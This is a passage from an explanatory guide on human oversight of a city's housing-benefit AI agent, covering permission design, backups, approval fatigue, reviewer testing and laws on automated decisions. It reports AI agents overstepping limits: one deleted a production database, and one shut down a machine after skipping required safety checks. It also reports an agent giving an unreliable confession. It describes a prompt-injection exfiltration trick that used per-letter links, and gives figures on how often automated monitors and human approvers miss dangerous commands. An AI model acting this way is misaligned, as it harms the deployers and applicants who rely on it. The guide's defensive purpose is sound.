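| Untrusted input, private data, and a way to send data out | Avoid | Needs supervision | The supervisor may approve an attack |
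| Untrusted input, sensitive systems, and changes but no way to send data out | Not covered | Needs supervision | The same |
| Untrusted input and outside effects, but nothing sensitive | Not covered | Permitted | An attacker can still cause harmful changes |
| Sensitive systems and outside effects, but only trusted input | Not covered | Permitted | The agent's own mistakes |

Willison raised the danger in the third row soon after Meta published the rule. He praised the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that runs a company's public website might have no access to secrets but still replace the home page with a fraudster's.

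The last row matters at least as much to a deployer. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only material from trusted authors. Such an agent complies with the rule but could still delete a database, as the PocketOS agent did. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

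The housing-benefit agent reads strangers' documents and has access to private finances. It completes the trifecta if it can also send data out. It doesn't email anyone, and its scripts have no network access, but it makes payments. If the model can choose the payee and write the reference line on a bank transfer, it can send a few words of someone's file to a stranger.

Attackers have used channels that seem just as narrow. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. As Willison recounts, Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following the links. Anthropic has since blocked this method. The city can close its payment channel by having ordinary software write the payment reference and take the payee from the case file.

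The agent would then fall outside the trifecta, but it would still have all three of Meta's properties because it moves money and adds to official files. The agent can't do its job without the first two, so the city has to control the third. Officials already decide each case after the agent makes a recommendation. The city can also have a person approve each payment or use another form of validation.

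Code can do most of this validation. It can check that the case system already records arrears of at least the amount requested, that the money is going to the account on file, and that nobody has paid the same arrears before. Nothing in an applicant's email can alter those checks. A fraudster would then have to get the account on file changed, so a person should confirm every change of bank details by calling a phone number the city already has.

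The city should also start a new session for each household and carry no memory over. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in one applicant's payslip could influence the next applicant's case.

### Four classes of action

Neither rule covers honest mistakes, so the deployer also has to sort the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether staff could reverse it.

| Class | When it applies | Examples for the housing-benefit agent |
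|---|---|---|
| Allow | A mistake would do little harm, reversible or not | Reading the current applicant's file; running a script in the sandbox |
| Allow with undo | A mistake would matter, but staff can notice it and reverse it in time | Filing a recommendation, with earlier versions kept; paying arrears after a hold until the end of the day |
| Require approval | A mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, but the job sometimes needs the action | Changing bank details; emailing an applicant about the household's finances, if the city adds that tool |
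| Forbid | The harm would be severe, or the job never needs the action | Deleting case records; exporting several households' files; changing its own permissions |

Delaying an action can move it into a safer class. A bank transfer is hard to recall once it has been sent, but easy to cancel while it is held until five o'clock. The delay only makes the transfer reversible if someone reviews the day's pending transfers before five.

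An action that is easy to reverse once can be hard to reverse when repeated many times. Correcting one wrongly labelled document might take three minutes, while correcting 5,000 would take 250 hours, so the policy check should count repeated actions and stop the agent at a threshold. Microsoft also points out that the same command can be routine on a disposable test machine and catastrophic on one that other systems depend on. An entry such as "restart a server" is therefore too broad to classify.

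The deployer should forbid new tools until someone has classified them. Microsoft found that an outside tool server could expand what it offered after approval without notice, so the deployer should compare the current list of tools with the one it reviewed.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

The second class depends on a working undo. Fokou's system saves a copy of whatever the agent is about to overwrite or delete, so staff can quickly reverse a single bad change. But if the agent's credentials allow it to delete the copy, one mistake can delete both the original and the copy, as happened at PocketOS.

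The city should keep its backups in a separate account and never give that account's credentials to the agent or the harness. Many storage services can also lock a copy so nobody can delete it for a set period, such as 30 days. Before launch, a tester should try to delete a dummy backup with each of the agent's credentials, then restore a real backup to the test system and time the restore.

Nightly backups of the city's files would limit the loss from a deletion, but one late in the afternoon could still wipe out most of a day's work on 400 cases. Backups also can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so actions that affect anything outside the city's systems need stricter control beforehand.

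### The case against approving everything

Having a person approve every action can take a lot of staff time, even if each check is brief. Suppose the housing-benefit agent makes ten tool calls per case, or 4,000 a day. Approving them at 15 seconds each would take almost 17 hours, more than two officials' working days, and 15 seconds isn't long enough to check much.

People who face many permission requests approve most of them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

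Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that tests attention more directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. But those two factors alone can't easily explain such a low rate.

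The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

An automated check is not a gate either, because it relies on a model's judgement. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant prompts, but he notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent evidence.

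Approving a whole plan works better than approving each step, at least judging by how much more often people object to plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Someone still has to read the plan. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes how an agent wiped the live systems behind his course platform using Terraform, a tool that can list its intended changes before making them. Grigorev had let the agent produce the list and make the changes without checking the list himself.

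The Singapore Consensus goes further, stating that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer, more complex chains of actions. Bengio and colleagues also cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. At other points, people can monitor the agent as it works, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. Deployers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

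Microsoft's engineers argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". They have moved much of the control into the runtime, the software environment where the agent works. The network boundary blocks uploads to unknown sites, and the intermediary prevents the agent from collecting credentials, so nobody has to review these actions.

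Microsoft's SRE Agent can read live systems on its own, but a person must still approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by the operation, the target and the evidence supporting it. The guard would let low-risk actions with up-to-date evidence go ahead and hold the rest for a person to approve.

One of the four incidents shows why the evidence matters. The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled a past case in its memory. Microsoft calls this guard the least settled part of its design. Microsoft's experience is good evidence for limiting credentials and network access, but it doesn't yet show that deployers can skip approval for serious changes.

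### What approval can carry as a gate

Approval is useful for actions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse. If the housing-benefit agent proposes five changes of bank details a day, an official can spend ten minutes on each, which is long enough to make the phone call, and finish the work in 50 minutes.

This is a hard gate only if the agent's account cannot complete the action. The agent prepares the change, and the official makes it from a separate account. If the agent is only told to ask first, the requirement is again just part of the prompt. An approval request that nobody answers should expire, as it does in Fokou's system, where the default limit is five minutes. A busy benefits office would need a longer limit.

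The approver also has to see what will happen. The harness should display the old and new account numbers and the applicant's original message, taken directly from the city's systems. The official should not have to rely on the agent's summary, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may write a reassuring description of the attacker's change.

Before launch, a reviewer can verify that no change of bank details goes through without an official's approval, but it is harder to establish whether officials will keep paying attention. The city can test this by occasionally planting false requests, such as a change to an account that the applicant never mentioned, and recording how often officials catch them. If officials miss many, the city should reduce the number of approval requests or add a second check.

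Some actions are so damaging that one person's attention should not be the only safeguard against them. An official who has approved five sound requests in a row may approve a sixth that deletes the city's case records, so the agent should not be able to request that deletion.

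## When the law requires a human in decisions about people

A deployer can usually choose which of an agent's actions need a person's approval, but the law may require human involvement in decisions about people. Laws differ mainly on when that involvement must happen. Some require a person to decide before anything takes effect. Others allow an automated decision first if the individual can appeal to a human, or let people opt out of automated decisions altogether.

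### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the strictest of these rules. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Although the article describes a right, it works as a ban. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes the right. A company therefore can't defend an unlawful system by pointing out that no applicant complained.

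The ban applies if there is a decision, it is solely automated and its effect is serious enough. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 add entitlement to, or denial of, a social benefit such as housing benefit. The ban therefore covers favourable decisions too, so an agent that grants housing benefit on its own needs a legal basis, just like one that refuses it.

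There are three exceptions:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the individual and the organisation.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the individual has explicitly agreed.

Every exception requires a person to be available after the automated decision. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the individual obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include the same rights. Such a law must also require sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

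The exceptions are even narrower for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An automated decision may rely on it only with the individual's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. Housing applications often contain such data, for instance when a tenant needs an extra room because of a disability.

A European city deciding housing benefit applications would find the contract and consent exceptions hard to use. Housing benefit isn't a contract. Consent is doubtful because, under the GDPR's preamble, it shouldn't be relied on where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority, and someone who can't pay the rent can't realistically refuse. The city would need a law that allows automated decisions. Germany has one for social benefits, which lets an authority issue a fully automated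 decision if nothing about the case needs an official's attention. In a country without such a law, an official has to decide every application.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

A company whose agent only recommends might argue that the ban doesn't apply because a person signs the decision. SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders, made a similar argument. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

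The Court disagreed and held that the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

If the Court had treated the score as mere preparation, it would also have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The general lesson is that a preparatory act can itself be an automated individual decision (Lölfing and Boardman, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*).

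The lesson may not fully apply to the housing-benefit agent. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, which was part of why the Court was concerned about a gap in protection. The city both runs the agent and employs the officials, so it can't claim that somebody else holds the explanation. A court would more likely examine whether the officials really made the decisions.

Under the 2018 guidelines, the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture isn't enough. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal applied this standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

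The city can judge whether officials are reviewing cases by checking that they had the applicant's file, enough time to read it and the power to reach a different result. If any of these is missing, the city should assume that the agent is making the decisions. A high rate of agreement with the agent is weaker evidence because, as with permission prompts, it doesn't prove carelessness.

Some outputs decide a case without looking like recommendations. A fraud flag may automatically suspend a household's payments. A priority ranking may leave an application at the bottom of the queue for months, and a missing payslip may cause the system to close the file. The city's inventory of effects should include all of these, and the team that built the agent may not think to mention them.

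### The right to an explanation

Anyone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit insufficient.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against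 the person's right to an explanation.

The words "actually applied" set a requirement that is hard to meet with a language model, because an agent's own account of why it refused someone is as unreliable as the PocketOS agent's confession was. The city should instead base its explanations on records of the income the script calculated, the documents it used and the limit it compared the income with.

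The city can also rerun a case with slightly different incomes to find where a refusal becomes a grant. Because the housing-benefit agent writes new code for each case, the city should rerun the original data several times too. If the same file sometimes leads to a grant and sometimes to a refusal, the city can't honestly explain the decision, and the agent isn't ready to decide such cases.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

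In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. By early December 2026, the EU had not adopted the change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also reluctant. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the Council's first draft appeared to drop the restructuring of the article. An April draft, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the ban with limited exemptions. It also clarified the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. That clarification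 would help lenders and insurers but not a benefits office.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, and talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament expects to do so in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Any line of the text may change until the final agreement (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

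The governments' position would also make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for personal data. It is unclear how far this would go, but people often have to request their data to discover that software decided their case. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), an article on a trade union institute's criticism of the package.

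### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its own rules for human oversight of "high-risk" uses of AI. Annex III lists these uses under eight headings, including education, employment, law enforcement, migration and essential services. The list includes filtering job applications and scoring consumers' credit. It also covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, which fairly describes the housing-benefit agent.

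A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but a system that profiles people never qualifies. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated evaluation of someone's economic situation. An agent that works out whether a household's income is low enough for benefit almost certainly does that, so the city can't exempt it by calling its output "preparatory".

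Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
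- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and tell individuals that it helps make decisions about them.

Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. An agent could decide 400 cases a day and comply with Article 14 as long as a capable official could step in. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For decisions about benefits, Article 22 of the GDPR determines whether a person has to decide, and the AI Act describes the skills and powers that person should have.

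The EU separated the AI amendments from the rest of the omnibus so that it could postpone these duties before their original start date of August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The amendments have been in force since July. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

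A European city that launches its benefits agent in December 2026 therefore has a year before the high-risk duties apply, but the GDPR's ban applies from the first case. The city should ask vendors now for the features in the AI Act's Article 14. A system that doesn't let officials override a result would be expensive to change in late 2027, and until then officials can't exercise real judgement with it.

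### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 22's general ban on significant decisions made solely by machine. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make most such decisions if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

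The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. If a decision relies even partly on health information, for example, a machine can't make it alone without explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

The new British text, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A clerk who clicks "accept" on every recommendation is probably not meaningfully involved.

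California's privacy agency has written more detailed rules, which took effect in January 2026. They cover the use of automated decision-making for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses that already use it for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must notify people before it uses the technology on them and must generally let them opt out and get a decision by other means. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the result. Some hiring and work-allocation tools have a separate exception.

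A business can also fall outside California's rules by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A launch reviewer can check these fairly precise criteria, and deployers elsewhere could use them to define proper human involvement. But the rules apply only to businesses of a certain size or type, so they don't cover a Californian city's own benefits office.

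Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027. It applies to technology that materially influences a consequential decision, so a human signature doesn't exempt an agent, although it may in California. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has to explain the technology's role, and the individual can correct wrong data and request human review. The deployer has to provide that review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, which leaves considerable room to argue that it isn't required.

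| Rule | When a person has to be involved | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, general rule | Before the decision takes effect | In force |
| GDPR, under an exception | On appeal | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No fixed point, but a trained person must be able to override or stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| British act, most decisions | On appeal | In force |
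| British act, decisions using sensitive data | Beforehand, unless a narrow exception applies | In force |
| California's rules | As an alternative for people who opt out, or on appeal | In force; existing users have until 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | On appeal after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

United States federal agencies follow a separate government-wide policy. Of the rules in the table, only the European ban and Britain's rule on sensitive data normally require a person to decide first. A company that operates in several of these places could build one process to the European standard, or vary the process by location and do the extra work of maintaining separate versions.

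### The argument over a right to a human decision

The usual justification for Article 22 is dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide to the provision, describes the concern that a person could become the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, a family about to lose its housing benefit deserves to have somebody consider its case and answer for the result, even if the calculation is correct.

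Involving a human also has a practical benefit, because people can notice things that no rule mentions. An official can see that an unusually large payslip includes a one-off redundancy payment, for example, and phone the applicant to check. Michigan automated its detection of unemployment fraud in 2013, and the system accused tens of thousands of people. The state's own review later found that the great majority of the accusations made by software alone were wrong. A large minority of those that staff had handled were also wrong, so human involvement helped but did not guarantee a correct decision.

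In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to have a human decide. He considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to third parties. He finds that none justifies the right in general. Human officials also make mistakes and discriminate, and their real reasons can be as hard to inspect as a machine's. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system properly designed and tested for error and bias.

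There is evidence that algorithms can make better bail decisions than judges. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City. In their simulation, following the algorithm could have reduced crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime. These gains were simulated on a narrow prediction task, and the algorithm was not tested in court. Still, anyone who wants to require a human judge for the defendants' sake has to explain why the requirement is justified if it keeps more of them in jail before trial.

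Huq's alternative depends on the audit, and benefit decisions are harder to audit than bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant it released comes back, but a city that wrongly refuses housing benefit usually learns of the mistake only if the applicant appeals, and many won't. To know whether its agent is well calibrated, the city would need experienced officials to decide a random sample of refusals again without seeing the agent's answers.

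Machine errors also tend to repeat. If one official misunderstands how to count a student's income, the mistake affects that official's cases, and a colleague may spot it. If the agent makes the same mistake in 2% of its 400 daily cases, it makes eight errors a day, or about 2,000 over 250 working days. But once staff find the agent's mistake, they can correct it everywhere at once.

Unlike a credit score, an agent built on a language model can take account of an applicant's explanation, so one fair criticism of credit scores doesn't apply to it. For example, it can process a letter about a redundancy payment and adjust the calculation. But an applicant can also insert instructions to the agent in the letter, and a persuasive letter may influence the model more than it should. For that reason alone, the agent that made a decision shouldn't also decide the appeal.

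Huq's case is strongest for favourable decisions. A mistaken grant costs the city some money, which it can budget for and may be able to recover, while making every eligible family wait for an official also harms them. His case is weaker for refusals, because a household can lose its home through a mistake that may never come to light. A gate that requires a person only before a refusal takes effect reflects this difference, although European law doesn't make the same distinction.

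### What the housing-benefit agent may decide alone

The stage at which the agent acts matters as much as how well it works. This table assumes that an official has already established any arrears the agent pays, so the payment carries out an earlier decision. If the agent itself determined whether the city owed the money, the row on grants would apply instead.

| Outcome | In the EU | In Britain |
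|---|---|---|
| Asking for a missing document | Alone, if silence doesn't lead to an automatic refusal | The same |
| Paying arrears that an official has established | Alone | Alone |
| Granting benefit in full | An official decides first, unless national law authorises automation | Alone with safeguards, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
| Refusing, reducing, stopping or reclaiming benefit | The same legal rule as for grants | The same legal rule as for grants, but the gate requires an official first |
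| Deciding an appeal | An official | An official |

An EU country's law authorising automation might also permit automatic refusals. The gate would still require an official for those, because a deployer's own rules can be stricter than the law.

In the United States, the main legal limit on a city may come from the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it stops their payments. An impartial decision-maker must base the result on the evidence and the legal rules, and give reasons. The Court later allowed the hearing to come after payments stop for disability benefits, and first-time applicants generally have weaker protection. A city lawyer should check which rule governs the particular benefit. Under any of these rules, it would be hard to defend using an agent that stopped payments without warning and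 only then invited complaints.

The choice between these rules greatly affects staffing. Suppose 60 of the agent's 400 daily recommendations are refusals and an official needs 20 minutes to review each. That is 20 hours of work a day, enough for about three officials on shifts of seven and a half hours. If officials must also decide the grants, at 20 minutes each, the total rises to about 133 hours a day and requires 18 officials. The agent would still save time on paperwork in the second case, but a city that had budgeted for three reviewers could not lawfully launch it.

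The software has to enforce the division, as it does for changes of bank details. A letter refusing benefit should go out only after a named official has entered a decision and reasons. A case should also go to an official if the agent finds health data or other sensitive data in the file, or can't tell whether the file contains any. Where the agent may grant benefit alone, its account needs a separate permission for full grants, so that it can't approve half of what a family asked for and record that as a grant.

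## Checking that human review of decisions about people works

The city's software can hold back a refusal until an official has entered a decision and reasons, but it can't make sure the official considered the case. An official who copies the agent's reasons and clicks "refuse" leaves much the same record as one who checked every payslip, so the city needs another way to tell them apart.

### What reviewers do with automated advice

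*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policies with research on how people use automated advice. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Most of the research suggests that people can't reliably provide the protection that any of these policies promise.

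People often rely too much on machines. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. But people also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. However, Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

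A reviewer who often disagrees with the machine is therefore not necessarily correcting it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested this. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

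Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was. They followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

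Participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms, not over-reliance. The advice still changed whom participants chose, though a manager who saw this much disagreement might think they were deciding independently. However, the experiment gave participants little reason to resist the discriminatory AI, because most would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had.

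Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger influence in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations and analysed 1,526 screenings by 528 participants. In each screening, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two White candidates and two from another group were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and gave some of them a degree of racial bias that they had measured in real language models.

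Participants chose White and other candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were swayed by them. But the candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't mean hiring someone worse. An official whose case file contradicts the agent's recommendation has more reason to disagree than these participants did.

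In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The study was small and simulated, but the task is close to what the city's officials will do.

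Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a survey of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a test of AI-drafted emergency department notes, one draft recorded a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the mention, and only the least experienced left it in (*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*). A clinician who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain, which may explain part of the difference. Benefits officials don't have that kind of memory of a case, so they need to work out their own answer from the file.

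### Four conditions for effective review

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power (they can prevent the harm), epistemic access (they know when and how to prevent it), self-control (they are in a state to act) and fitting intentions (they want to prevent it). A deployer can check all four before launch.

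**Power to change the outcome.** An "override" button may have no effect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and still be able to carry out the rejected action. The city should have an official grant benefit in a test case where the agent recommended refusal, then check that the refusal letter isn't sent and the payment starts. It should also look for less obvious obstacles, such as a rule that a supervisor must countersign every grant that goes against the agent's recommendation.

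The official needs access to the applicant's documents, the benefit rules and the agent's calculation. The city can check this by asking an official to decide ten closed cases using only the review screen. If the official has to search another system for a tenancy agreement, the screen doesn't show everything needed for the review.

The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for the documents. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people who knew how an algorithm worked still didn't learn to disregard its poor advice. Showing officials the agent's real mistakes is more useful, although training doesn't eliminate over-reliance.

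**Freedom from overload.** Sterz and colleagues give the example of a monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Exhaustion and time pressure have similar effects. The city can check how many cases each official must decide in a shift and what other work they must do during it.

**The right incentives.** Officials have a reason to agree with the agent if their manager counts closed cases, because agreeing is quicker, or if their department is trying to cut spending on benefits. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. As part of the launch review, the city should read the officials' performance targets and ask what would happen to an official who overturned ten refusals in a week.

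Some officials will also avoid disagreeing with the agent if they have to write a report only when they disagree. The form they fill in should be equally long whether they agree or disagree.

### A procedure for each case

Officials should see the file before the recommendation. Otherwise they can anchor on the recommendation, which means they adjust too little from it and pay more attention to evidence that supports it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people read a defendant's case file with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it.

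The city could handle each case like this:

1. The official opens the documents, enters the household's income and rent, and records a provisional decision.
2. The software then shows the agent's figures and recommendation beside the official's.
3. The official resolves any difference by finding the document that settles it.
4. The official enters a final decision and reasons that cite figures from the file, whether or not they agree with the agent.

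Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they use an algorithm's advice. However, officials like such systems less, and the agent saves them less time. The agent still collects the documents and calculates the income, but the official has to redo part of the calculation.

If officials review only recommended refusals, they know what the agent concluded before opening the file. The city can make the recommendation harder to guess by mixing in some recommended grants. Reviewing 15 of these a day, at 20 minutes each, would add five hours of work daily. In a country where officials have to decide every application anyway, mixing grants and refusals adds no work.

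The three officials who review the day's 60 refusals have 22.5 hours between them, and the reviews take 20. If one official is ill, the other two have time for only 45 files. The city has to decide beforehand whether the other 15 wait or somebody from another team reviews them, because otherwise the officials will probably cut each review from 20 minutes to 15. Trained cover is better, because waiting harms families who are owed the money.

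Twenty minutes should be an average, since some files need five and others need an hour. The agent could flag cases it is unsure about, but agents differ in how useful their flags are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Reviewers can spend longer on a case because it was flagged, but they should review every refusal, flagged or not.

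### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The city learns very little by asking officials whether they would notice a mistake. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

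A better test is to plant errors and count how many the officials catch. The city can take cases that experienced staff have settled, remove the names, and attach a wrong recommendation to some of them. The errors should resemble mistakes the agent makes, such as treating a one-off redundancy payment as monthly income. Some should be omissions, such as leaving a dependent child out of a calculation. *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

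The test also needs many files in which the refusal is correct. An official who granted every application would catch every planted error, so the city also has to count correct refusals that officials overturn. If most of the test files contained errors, officials would search harder than they do in their normal work.

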